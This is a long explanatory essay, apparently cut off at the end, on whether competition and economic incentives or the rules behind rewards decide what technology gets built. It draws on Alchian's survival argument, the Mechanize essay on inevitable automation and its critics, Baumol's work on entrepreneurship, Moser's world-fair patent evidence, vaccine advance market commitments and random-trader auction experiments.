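# Does market selection determine what gets built? Economic incentives and the values that technology ends up serving

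## What it means for the market to decide what gets built

Market selection means that projects, products and firms that attract enough revenue or investment survive and grow, while others shrink or close. For example, a bakery with a queue outside opens a second shop, while an empty one across the street closes. Similarly, an idea for a drug, a reactor or a computer program has no effect until someone supplies the money, labour and materials to carry it out, and in a market economy much of that supply goes to whoever can promise a return.

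The claim that whatever attracts the resources needed to realise a decision will shape reality can mean three different things. It may mean only that nothing comes into existence without resources, which is close to a truism. It may be a causal claim that competition for revenue and investment determines which things come into existence. Or it may be a claim about values, that what people end up building shows what they care about. Hardly anyone would dispute the truism, which makes the causal claim and the value claim seem more certain than is justified.

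### Three readings of one sentence

The truism holds wherever the resources come from. A palace that a king built with forced labour got the resources it needed, and so did the late-stage trial of M72/AS01E, a candidate tuberculosis vaccine. The drug company GSK took the vaccine through mid-stage trials, then brought in the Gates Medical Research Institute as a partner in 2020 to carry it further (Gates MRI, 2026). Two charities, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, are paying for the final trial, which has enrolled 20,000 people in five countries, according to Wellcome's *Manufacturer agreed for the M72/AS01E TB vaccine candidate, pending trial outcomes*. Neither project got its resources by competing for customers. The truism also rules nothing out and predicts nothing, because anything that exists must have had the resources it took.

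The claim that the market decides what gets built is causal, so it has to rule out some outcomes. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest version of it in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and the essay ends with a hiring notice. They hold that physical constraints and economic incentives have together already settled the course of civilisation, and that "humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone now chooses. Their claim would be false if two societies with the same knowledge and competitive pressures ended up with lastingly different technologies.

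The forum post *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* makes a more everyday version of the argument, that companies generally give customers what they want because rivals outcompete the ones that don't. The post applies this to AI developers and concludes that market forces and regulation will shape the values of AI systems more than the developers' own convictions will. It differs somewhat from the Mechanize essay in giving regulation a role alongside the market. The post also concedes that, because training and running large systems is cheaper at scale, AI development may stay concentrated in a few firms, which would weaken the competition the argument relies on.

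Projects also compete for resources inside firms, well before any product reaches a buyer. Christensen and Bower studied why leading companies lose their lead. They found that established firms developed all kinds of technologies, even radical ones, as long as existing customers needed them. The same firms failed to develop simpler technologies that at first suited only emerging markets, because managers gave money and people to projects aimed at powerful customers. This is good evidence that expected revenue steers resources, but weaker evidence that it determines which technologies exist, because newcomers developed the neglected ones and eventually used them to beat the established firms.

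The value claim needs different premises. Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, a method called revealed preference, which Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, traces to Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson. But people can only choose among things they can afford. If someone buys a $20 medicine because she can't afford the $2,000 one, her choice doesn't show which she would prefer. To get from "people paid for this" to "people value this most", we have to assume that spending reflects wants rather than budgets, and that people outside the transaction either don't matter or don't mind.

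The causal claim and the value claim are also independent of each other. One can believe that competition leaves firms no choice and also believe that it drives them to build things almost nobody would have picked. Barnett and his co-authors argue under one heading that full automation is inevitable and under another that it is desirable. Their case for its being desirable rests on material abundance and medical cures, and they never argue that automation must be good because investors will pay for it.

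### Five more terms

An *incentive system* is the set of rules and practices (patents, taxes, liability, insurance, pay, procurement) that determines which actions are rewarded and by how much. For example, a city will get heavy loads of refuse if it pays its contractor by the tonne, but punctual collections if it pays by the number of households served.

*Willingness to pay* is the most a buyer would pay for something. It depends on income as well as on how much the buyer wants the thing. A banker may offer $300 for a taxi to avoid walking in the rain, while a cleaner carrying a sick child can offer only $15.

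An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. For example, vaccinating a child makes infection a little less likely for the child next door, whose parents pay nothing. Naudé expresses this in the notation of decision theory. An agent that considers only its own interest picks the action L that maximises E[U(L)], the expected value of the utility U that the action brings to the agent. If the action also imposes a cost C(L) on others, an agent that took this cost into account would maximise E[U(L) − C(L)] instead. The two formulas can favour different actions, and ordinary prices give firms a reason to follow only the first.

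A *markup* is the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, as a share of that cost. A dose that costs $2 to make and sells for $3 has a markup of 50 percent.

*Value-aligned* is the hardest of these terms to define. Naudé calls an AI system aligned when it does what it should do and no harm, and value-aligned when it shares human values. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the phrase "human values" is notoriously imprecise. One prominent remedy is to define values as preferences, but this comes from the same theory of rational choice that economists use, so starting with it would settle half of the value claim by definition. It is safer to call a system value-aligned when it acts on the values of the people it affects, whatever form those values take. A hospital's scheduling program that gives the next free slot to the sickest patient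 is value-aligned if patients and staff agree that need should come first. Often the user and the other people affected want different things. A program that helps a landlord find the highest rent each tenant will bear acts on the landlord's wishes and against the tenants', so calling it value-aligned is informative only if we specify whose values we mean.

### Two treatments

Suppose two treatments would each cost $1 billion to develop, give every patient the same gain in health, and cost nothing to manufacture. Treatment A is for a disease with 1 million patients, who pay $2,000 each. Treatment B is for a disease with 20 million patients, who can pay $20 each. Now suppose a public buyer pays the developer an extra $50 for each course of B.

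| | Treatment A | Treatment B | B with the $50 top-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| Revenue per patient | $2,000 | $20 | $70 |
| Total revenue | $2.0 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Development cost | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Left for the developer | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $0.4 billion |

Without the top-up, investors fund A but not B, although B would produce twenty times the health gain for the same research spending. With the top-up, both treatments reach patients.

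The $1 billion is a realistic round number. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates the median cost of a new drug at $708 million and the mean at $1.31 billion, after adjusting for failed projects and the cost of capital. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates a mean of $879 million on a similar basis.

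Whether anyone develops B depends on both demand and the rule. B needs $50 per patient to cover its costs. Patients provide $20 of that, so the rule has to provide at least $30 before anyone might develop B. The patients and their disease are the same in the second and third columns, so the rule alone accounts for the difference between no treatment and a treatment.

Demand still matters, because the public buyer pays per course and a treatment that patients refuse earns nothing at any level of subsidy. At $70 a course, the developer needs a little over 14 million patients to break even, so if only 10 million want the treatment, B loses money even with the top-up. Even when the top-up makes B viable, A remains the better investment. Investors with only $1 billion to place would still choose A unless the public buyer added more than $80 a course. How far a rule can redirect what people build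 therefore depends partly on whether capital is scarce.

An incentive system is at work in all three columns, though people notice the top-up in the third because it was added last. A's developer can charge $2,000 for a pill that costs nothing to make only because something, most likely a patent, stops other firms from copying it. Without that protection, rivals would push the price down towards the cost of production, which is zero in this example. A would then earn nothing, and investors would fund neither treatment.

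The $20 is also ambiguous, because B's patients may be poor or may not much want the treatment. Revenue is the same either way, so only someone who knows the patients' incomes could tell which it is.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe how donors tried a top-up of this kind for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that, by a World Health Organization estimate, was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Manufacturers who joined agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years, and each received a share of the fund in proportion to the supply it promised. A firm that committed to 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year secured 15 percent of the money, or $225 million, paid as a subsidy on its first sales.

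Tying the money to capacity mattered because a flat subsidy per dose, like the $50 in the example, would let a lone supplier build a small plant and still collect the entire fund, only more slowly. Setting the level of the payment is also difficult, because the buyer does not know the lowest sum a firm would accept. In the example, paying $50 a course costs the public $1 billion, $400 million more than paying $30, but a buyer who offers too little gets no treatment at all. Kremer and colleagues calculate that, on one set of assumptions, paying $3.50 a dose was better than paying $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4 percent risk that the firms would refuse it.

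By the time the three economists wrote, more than 150 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccine. It is less clear whether the scheme caused this, and the economists, who had helped to design it, say they lack a valid counterfactual. Their best evidence is a comparison with rotavirus vaccine, which donors bought for the same countries over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for pneumococcus than for rotavirus. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the rule sped up supply. It cannot show that a rule can create a product that would not otherwise have existed, as happens with treatment B, because the pneumococcal vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge.

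### Where the views part

On one view, competition determines the course of technology, and rules mostly change its timing. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay or regulate a technology, but they think no one can forgo one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Treatment B offers no such advantages, so their argument may not apply to it, which raises the question of how many technologies it does apply to.

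A rival view holds that the rules that set the rewards determine what gets built. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago argues that people can deliberately advance some technologies ahead of others. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, grants that humanity is not a very coordinated agent now but sees no reason why it must stay that way. Some who favour this view add that economic theory helps make the markets it describes, a thesis known as performativity.

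The remaining view, which concerns values, is that market demand is a good though imperfect guide to what people care about. Its defenders can admit that $20 understates what B is worth to a poor patient and still doubt that any committee would have guessed better.

The disputes over competition and rules are factual. One is about whether competition leaves one workable path or several, and the other is about whether changing the rewards changes which technologies arrive or only when they arrive. The dispute over demand is about how far willingness to pay differs from benefit once income, externalities and markups are taken into account, and whether anything else tracks benefit more closely. These disputes have practical importance for AI because companies can use AI systems to rank projects by expected return. A system that ranked the two treatments that way would put A first with or without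 the top-up.

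## The view that competition fixes the course of technology

The best case for this view is that competition removes companies that fail to do what is profitable, so the survivors end up looking much the same whatever their founders wanted. This argument does not assume that people in business are greedy or clever.

### Survival without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected to the textbook assumption of his day that firms choose whatever brings the highest profit. When the future is uncertain, each choice has a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap. A manager who wants to maximise profit still has no rule for choosing between a plan with a higher average profit but a risk of large loss and a safer plan with a lower average. Alchian therefore set aside managers' aims and asked which firms survive. He argued that firms survive if they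 make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever reasoning their managers used.

He pictured thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which one can predict where all the traffic will soon be, although none of the travellers planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, because different travellers can now keep going.

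The same reasoning lets an economist predict changes that no firm intends. Suppose wages rise and every firm keeps its workforce as it was. Firms that already used few workers for each machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the industry becomes more mechanised, with fewer workers per machine in the average firm.

Milton Friedman went further than Alchian in 1953, arguing that economists may treat firms as profit maximisers because this assumption sums up the conditions for survival, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). In Alchian's account, a firm needs only to make some profit and beat its actual competitors, just as a race among idle runners still has a winner. Stephen Enke had tried to bring this account closer to profit maximisation in 1951 by arguing that where firms compete actively, only those close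 to the best possible position will earn enough to last. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists and mainstream defenders of profit maximisation both value Alchian's article highly.

The argument has several steps, and each step needs an assumption.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Firms do different things | Somebody tries the profitable course |
| Some firms earn more than others | Conduct explains the difference better than luck does |
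| Firms that lose money shrink or close | No owner, lender or government keeps covering the losses |
| Profitable firms grow and others copy them | The firms keep doing what worked, and rivals can see what it was |
| Profitable conduct becomes the norm | Conditions hold for long enough, and the conduct still pays once it is common |

Alchian doubted some of these assumptions. To show how much luck can explain, he borrowed an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm's long survival is therefore poor evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started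 when it did.

He also doubted that copying and trial and error lead firms to the best practice. He compared them to a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the heap, because it would have to go down first. Blume and Easley add that losses can close a firm only if it runs out of its own earnings or investors refuse it capital. They report that later models confirm the survival argument for some economies but not others.

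For technology, the assumption that matters most is that somebody tries the profitable course. Alchian separated the chance that a practice appears at all from the chance that it survives once it has appeared. In the simplest case the two multiply:

P(in use) = P(someone tries it) × P(it survives if tried)

Competition can select only among designs that people have tried, so a much better design can be less likely to end up in use. Suppose design X would survive 90 percent of the time if tried but has only a 1 percent chance of being tried, while design Y would survive 30 percent of the time and has a 50 percent chance of being tried. X then has a 0.9 percent chance of ending up in use, and Y has a 15 percent chance.

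Even if every assumption in the table holds, the argument explains which firms survive under given conditions, but not why those conditions exist. In Alchian's story, the travellers end up on whichever road has the petrol, and somebody can move the petrol. To conclude that competition fixes the course of technology, we must also assume that physics and human needs put the petrol on the same road in every society.

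### The argument for a settled future

Barnett and colleagues try to supply that premise. They describe technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones, so nobody can build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. In their view, people discover this tree rather than design it.

Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues cite the sociologist Robert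 K. Merton, who thought multiple discoveries were normal in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. They see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, terraced fields, street grids, a concept of zero, dyed cotton, currency, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina.

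They apply the same argument to AI. A machine can in principle do any task, they argue, so AI could raise productivity almost everywhere, and a country that declined it would quickly fall behind. They doubt that people could settle for AI that only assists workers, because they expect full replacement, which removes the human bottleneck, to beat assistance in virtually every job. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, for example, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The wage example in Alchian's article makes this more plausible, since firms that use less labour can take over an industry even if most managers would rather keep their staff.

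Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, so they benefit if engineers believe that automation will happen whether or not those engineers work on it. This is a good reason to check the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### What simultaneous invention can establish

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that it will appear, that it will appear at about a certain time, that it will take a certain form, or that certain people will control it. Simultaneous invention is much better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

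This view is strongest on whether a technology appears. If Hall had never lived, Héroult would still have found the process for smelting aluminium in the same year, so the invention did not depend on one gifted person. But Hall and Héroult knew the same chemistry and lived in industrial economies where cheap aluminium would sell and a patent would reward the inventor. Bell and Gray worked in the same country under the same patent law. Because the inventors in each pair faced similar rewards, these cases cannot show what any of them would have invented under different ones.

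The examples also come from a biased sample, because nobody can list the inventions that were possible but never made. There could be thousands of them, and the list of inventions that two people made independently would still be the same.

The evidence on timing is good over short periods, as the month between the two jet engines suggests, but there are wide gaps over longer periods. Drago points out that the ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer to track the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody built a machine as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

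Sometimes few methods would work, which is presumably why Hall and Héroult used the same one. Other technologies can take more forms. Barnett and colleagues treat the fact that Mesopotamians wrote on clay and Egyptians on papyrus as local detail, but such details can decide how much effect a technology has. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters where a European printer needed a few dozen letters, so movable type transformed Europe first. A defender can rightly answer that the difference eventually disappeared, since computers now set Chinese text as easily as Latin text, but people lived with it for several hundred years.

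Simultaneous invention is least informative about who will control a technology. Bell's application was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth, and Bell received the patent. Even if someone was bound to invent the telephone in the 1870s, the order of filing and the patent office's rules helped decide who profited from it. Similarly, one can accept that automation is coming and still think it undecided whether a few companies, many small owners or the public will own the machines.

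Comparing isolated societies tests the whole claim better than simultaneous invention does, because the Aztecs and the Spanish did not share rulers, laws or a religion. But the results are mixed. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed separately. Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for carts, wagons or pottery. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago rejects that explanation because people can push carts by hand, and because the Incas loaded their llamas but did not harness them.

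A defender could say that carts would not have been worth the effort on rough ground. This is harder to say of the Maya, who built raised and paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. If the defence succeeds, the claim becomes that societies develop the same technologies when they face the same circumstances, which may well include laws and customs.

### Bans that failed and bans that held

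If competition fixes the course of technology, attempts to forbid useful technologies should fail. Barnett and colleagues give several examples of such failures. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. In the early nineteenth century, Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a back door, but the effort collapsed within five years. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop their spread.

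Most of these governments were trying to control who had a technology. Britain wanted to keep its machines, and the monarchies licensed presses because they wanted some printing to continue. The American government used encryption itself. The examples are therefore good evidence that an existing technology is hard to confine, especially when it consists of designs or code that one person can carry. They are weaker evidence that nobody could have prevented its development.

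Some efforts to confine a technology have also lasted a long time. China kept the secret of silk-making from spreading west for centuries after it began selling silk there, although foreigners could have made fortunes by copying it. The essay contains no count of failed and successful bans, and a fair count would be hard to make, since a technology that people suppressed early may have left no record.

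Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent successes in controlling a technology. They accept that regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but they think this was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job at a similar price. They think the real test is a technology with no substitute, and they count nuclear weapons as one because conventional weapons are orders of magnitude less powerful.

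This distinction is reasonable and makes the theory more precise, but it also narrows what the theory claims. Most products have substitutes, so the theory now leaves room for choice about most of them. Drago gives the example of renewable power. Governments and investors funded it for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and it became cheap partly because of that funding. A defender can reply that renewables fit the theory because they are one of several energy options, but the choice among those options affects the climate, so the freedom the theory allows is not trivial.

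Barnett and colleagues write that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that it would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to bring a meaningful competitive advantage. Cloning became feasible only about a generation ago, so they think the absence of clones is weak evidence. They may be right that a slow reward tempts few people. But a country able to raise a thousand copies of its best mathematician might gain a great deal, which would make the restraint more impressive. Whether cloning is a counterexample therefore depends largely on how much advantage it is estimated to bring, and people can adjust that estimate after they have seen what happened.

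### Whether people can choose the order

Drago accepts that technologies depend on earlier ones, but denies that this settles the order in which all of them are developed. Defensive and offensive tools for computer security, for instance, need similar prior knowledge, so the offensive ones don't have to come first. Deliberately advancing some technologies ahead of others is called differential technological development, and Drago thinks the modern AI industry is an example. Google published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. Drago also cites the Moon landings, which the United States pursued outside normal commercial incentives and which gave the makers of integrated circuits a stable early market.

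A defender can say that all these choices only changed when technologies arrived. If Google had kept the transformer to itself, someone else would probably have found it, as Merton's pattern suggests, and the Moon programme may only have brought forward chips that computer makers would have wanted anyway. Examples alone cannot settle the matter, because we cannot observe the 1960s without the Moon programme. But the defender has then accepted that people can change when technologies arrive, and speeding up or delaying some but not others can change the order in which they arrive.

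Another objection is that one person's decision can sometimes change the course of history. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed. On this view, if small decisions can have such large effects, differences between possible histories will grow over time and their technologies will diverge.

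A defender of this view can answer that Petrov affected whether civilisation would continue, and that survivors of a war would have had to rediscover the same electricity and antibiotics. The evidence on simultaneous invention supports this answer for inventors, because when one drops out another takes over, but it doesn't show that the effects of political decisions even out in the same way. A war that set technology back by centuries would also matter enormously to the people who lived during those centuries, even if the set of possible inventions stayed the same.

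A self-described technodeterminist makes this objection in *Water Above the Ocean*. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that must reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. The essay accepts that incentives pull societies in a common direction but points out that much of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, some of it frozen for over a million years. It argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire, but that how this happened mattered. Canada and Australia gained their independence slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay also cites the Amish, who have kept their way of life despite the pressures of the modern economy. A defender could reply that the Amish survive because a larger state protects them, and that in harsher times a more efficient neighbour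 would have conquered them. The essay makes much the same point about the feudal era. If so, whether competition removes a community depends on the institutions around it.

The remaining reply is that humanity may become better at coordinating. Barnett and colleagues reason from the past, when each ruler or company acted alone and feared that a rival would go ahead. If countries could verify that nobody was building a certain system, each would have less reason to build it. The obvious objection is that coordination on this scale may take a century to develop, while advanced AI may take much less time. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who relies on coordination, but it concerns speed and does not settle whether the outcome is fixed.

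### Can anyone test "only delayed"?

Barnett and colleagues hold that bans "only delay the inevitable". Drago calls their position unfalsifiable, because a defender can always say that a missing technology was not advantageous enough or that it will arrive later. He is right about the claim as it stands, since waiting cannot refute a prediction that has no deadline.

A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose a ban has the same chance h of breaking down each year. The chance that it still holds after t years is then:

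P(holds for t years) = (1 − h)^t

If h is 2 percent, the ban has a 55 percent chance of lasting thirty years but less than a 2 percent chance of lasting two hundred. Any constant risk above zero makes failure practically certain eventually, so we learn very little from calling failure "inevitable" unless we know how large h is.

If the ban on human cloning had a 10 percent chance of failing each year, it would have had only a 4 percent chance of lasting thirty years. Thirty years without human clones fits a yearly risk of 2 percent quite well, and a risk of zero even better. The record on cloning is therefore evidence against the idea that such restraint quickly collapses, but it can't show that people will refrain forever. Much shorter episodes, such as the pauses at some AI companies in 2026, are even weaker evidence about the long run.

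The result also depends on h staying constant. If it starts at 2 percent a year and halves every decade as countries get better at monitoring one another, the ban has about a two-thirds chance of never failing. The claim of inevitability therefore assumes that better coordination will not reduce the risk fast enough. The risk could also rise, for example if the technology became cheaper and more people could build it in secret.

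To turn the claim into a testable prediction, its defenders would have to estimate a technology's advantage before they know whether anyone will build it. They would also have to specify how close a substitute must be to count, how similar two technologies must be to count as the same one, and what period the prediction covers. They could then check whether technologies with a high estimated advantage appear in nearly every society able to make them, and whether bans on them break down sooner than bans on other technologies. Barnett and colleagues have done none of this, though their remarks on substitutes and on how quickly the reward comes are a sensible start.

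Their position also contains a tension. They say that humanity will develop technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, but also that people can delay particular ones. If a ban holds back one technology for thirty years while research on others continues, the order changes. "Roughly" can cover small changes, but hardly one that lasts a generation. A delay may also prevent most of the harm from a technology that still arrives eventually, for example if a ban holds back a method of attacking computer networks until engineers have finished the defence against it.

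## The view that the rules behind rewards decide, and the part economic theory plays

On a rival view, people largely decide what gets rewarded, or which road has the petrol in Alchian's story, through patent law, taxes, courts, public budgets and custom. What gets built then follows from those incentives. Incentives differ between places and people can change them, so the outcome is open. On this view, economic theory describes how people respond to rewards but does not itself shape what gets built. Merchants responded to prices long before anyone had a theory of them.

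Douglass North, who shared the 1993 Nobel prize in economics, gave this view its usual vocabulary. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), he defined institutions as the rules of the game in a society, and treated firms, parties and other organisations as the players. The rules include customs as well as laws, and they matter only to the extent that someone enforces them. Players acquire the skills that the rules reward. In North's favourite example, people form pirate crews and get better at piracy where piracy pays, and form firms where manufacturing pays.

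North also applied the idea to invention. According to Moser's *Patents and Innovation in Economic History*, he and Robert Thomas argued in 1973 that property rights in ideas helped to trigger Britain's Industrial Revolution. Britain's Statute of Monopolies had replaced royal monopolies with such rights in 1624. But Britain industrialised more than a century later and differed from its neighbours in many other ways, so its history alone cannot show that the statute mattered without a comparison between societies with different rules.

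### Where ambitious people put their effort

Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, compared societies across two thousand years. He defined entrepreneurs as people who are ingenious in finding ways to add to their own wealth, power and prestige. They need not be useful. They may invent a better loom, or they may engage in rent-seeking, which means capturing existing wealth (through a legal privilege, for instance) without producing more. He hypothesized that every society has plenty of entrepreneurs, and that the rules behind rewards determine whether they do productive work or seek rents.

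In ancient Rome, a man of rank could respectably get rich from land, moneylending or public office. Cicero, by all accounts an honest governor, made 2.2 million sesterces from his term in Cilicia, more than three times what he elsewhere called a luxurious annual income. Trade and industry carried a stigma, and former slaves did much of the work. The Romans knew some sophisticated techniques but did not apply them widely in practice, whereas several of the same inventions spread quickly in medieval Europe. Baumol thinks the rewards help explain the difference. He applies the same reasoning to imperial China, where an official post was the best route to wealth and able men spent years studying for the examinations. In early medieval Europe, a younger son without land could do best by fighting, so ingenuity went into warfare.

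This challenges the idea that inventions spread because they are useful. A defender of that idea can answer that the inventions did eventually spread, but they took about a thousand years to do so.

Baumol's historical evidence is weaker than his argument. He worked from other historians' books and wrote that his examples "hardly 'prove'" that behaviour follows the rules. He took one example, a story in which the emperor Tiberius beheads the inventor of unbreakable glass, from the historian Moses Finley, who had no opinion on whether it was true. Archaeologists have also found many more Roman water mills than Finley's generation knew about, as Andrew Wilson described in *Machines, Power and the Ancient Economy* (2002), so Rome may have neglected its technology less than Baumol supposed. The causation could also run the other way. In an empire that lived by farming and conquest, land and office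 may have been honourable because they brought wealth.

### Invention in countries without patents

Better evidence comes from the nineteenth century, when neighbouring countries with similar knowledge had very different patent laws. In *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, Moser (2003) compared what these countries invented. Because countries without patent laws have no patent records, she used the catalogues of two world fairs, at London's Crystal Palace in 1851 and in Philadelphia in 1876. The exhibits included inventions with and without patents. Committees chose them for novelty and usefulness and turned away more than two-thirds of applicants.

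Moser's model explains why the law might change what people invent. An inventor can take out a patent, which requires publishing the invention and expires after T years, or keep the invention secret for as long as possible. Suppose a patented invention keeps a fraction d of its earnings from each year to the next, and a secret one keeps a fraction s. Secrecy pays at least as well when:

1 / (1 − s) ≥ (1 − d^T) / (1 − d)

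With a fourteen-year patent and d at 0.9, the right-hand side is about 7.7. For an invention that is hard to copy, with s at 0.9, the left-hand side is 10, so the inventor does better by keeping it secret. For one that is easier to copy, with s at 0.8, the left-hand side is 5, so the inventor does better with a patent. In a country without patents, T is zero and so is the right-hand side. Inventions that are easy to copy then lose their best protection, which gives inventors a reason to work on things they can hide.

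The fairs fit this prediction. Switzerland and Denmark had no effective patent law in 1851, and scientific instruments made up 27 percent of Swiss exhibits and 23 percent of Danish ones. No other country's share exceeded 14 percent, and Britain's was 8 percent. Instruments were hard to copy. Twelve German experts tried to reconstruct a Swiss maker's watch springs and failed. To protect a shared secret, one group of Swiss watchmakers agreed to take no apprentices and kept to this for seventeen years.

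The Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, so its exhibits at the two fairs can be compared before and after the change. Food processing, another field where secrecy worked well, rose from 11 percent of Dutch exhibits to about a third or slightly more. The share also rose in countries that kept their patents, from roughly 4 to nearly 16 percent by Moser's estimates, so perhaps half of the Dutch increase would have happened anyway.

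Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the total amount of innovation. Switzerland sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants to the Crystal Palace, more than any other visiting country except Belgium. In Germany, however, Donges and Selgert (2021) found that exhibits at world fairs increased significantly after some regions adopted Prussian patent law. They attribute the increase to stronger competition and a freer flow of knowledge. Rules may therefore affect both how much people invent and what they invent, but the evidence is more consistent for what they invent.

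These results rest on few countries. The published version, Moser (2005), covers twelve countries in 1851 and ten in 1876, and the only ones without patents were Switzerland, Denmark and later the Netherlands. All three are small, and a small home market may favour some industries over others. Moser controls for population, but with so few cases this can't fully separate the effect of size from that of patent law. She responds more convincingly to the suggestion that the Swiss had always made watches. Early in the nineteenth century, so many watchmakers in the Jura were out of work that local authorities tried to retrain them, and the industry became prominent only later.

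Moser's own later work poses a harder problem for the rules view. In 1851 a British patent cost more than £100, about four times the average annual income, while an American could get one cheaply by post. Moser (2012) found that 89 percent of British exhibits had no patent and that inventors' choices hardly responded to the differences in law. If rules steered behaviour closely, Americans would have patented far more of their inventions. Inventors' choices depended instead on whether a rival could work out the invention by examining it, so the effect of a rule depends on the technology it applies to. Among American chemical exhibits at the fairs, none had a patent in 1851, but about a fifth did by 1893, after advances in chemical analysis had made secrets harder to keep.

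Rules can also determine what a technology is used for, even when every country adopts it. In *Same Radio, Different Citizens*, McCord and Koralus compare three uses of the same transmitters in the 1930s and 1940s. The BBC was funded by a licence fee and could broadcast demanding programmes. American stations sold advertising and needed large audiences, so they broadcast entertainment. The state controlled Soviet radio. The three countries also had different politics, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of funding. But it does show that someone who knew only that radio was bound to be invented would know little about how it would be used.

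### Traders who choose at random

Everyone in these examples was pursuing a reward, but Gode and Sunder (1993) studied a market whose traders were not. They replaced the people in a double auction with programs that named prices at random. In this kind of market, which economists often run in the laboratory, buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices at the same time, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer program had a value for the item, and each seller program had a cost. In one version, the programs could name any price. In the other, a buyer could not bid above its value and a seller could not ask for less than its cost.

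Gode and Sunder scored the market by comparing the total gains from trade with the largest total possible. With the budget limit in place, the random programs captured close to 100 percent of the possible gains, even though they had no goals or memory and did not learn.

A small example shows how this is possible. Two buyers value an item at $10 and $6, and two sellers can supply it at a cost of $3 and $8. The total gain is largest, at $7, when the $10 buyer trades with the $3 seller and nobody else trades. Programs without a limit keep trading until both items are sold, even at a loss, which reduces the total gain to $5. With the limit, the $6 buyer can never trade with the $8 seller. The $10 buyer also has a wider range of possible bids, so more of its bids are high enough to succeed. If one random buyer meets one random seller at a time, and sellers ask anything up to $12, the $10 buyer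 and the $3 seller make the first trade about two times in three. The average total gain is $6.34, or 91 percent of the maximum.

None of the programs went out of business, so the kind of selection Alchian described cannot explain the result. Gode and Sunder attributed it to the structure of the auction.

Critics have replied that the budget limit is not really a rule of the market. Real exchanges let people make losing trades, so a program that never makes them already has a little rationality built in. Gode and Sunder stated the claim more carefully in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (1997), saying that a market's observable rules produce high efficiency when individuals stay within them. But the result covers only how a market distributes existing goods among buyers whose budgets someone has set in advance, so the same auction would give treatment B's patients exactly what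 their $20 could buy.

### A formula that traders carried on to the floor

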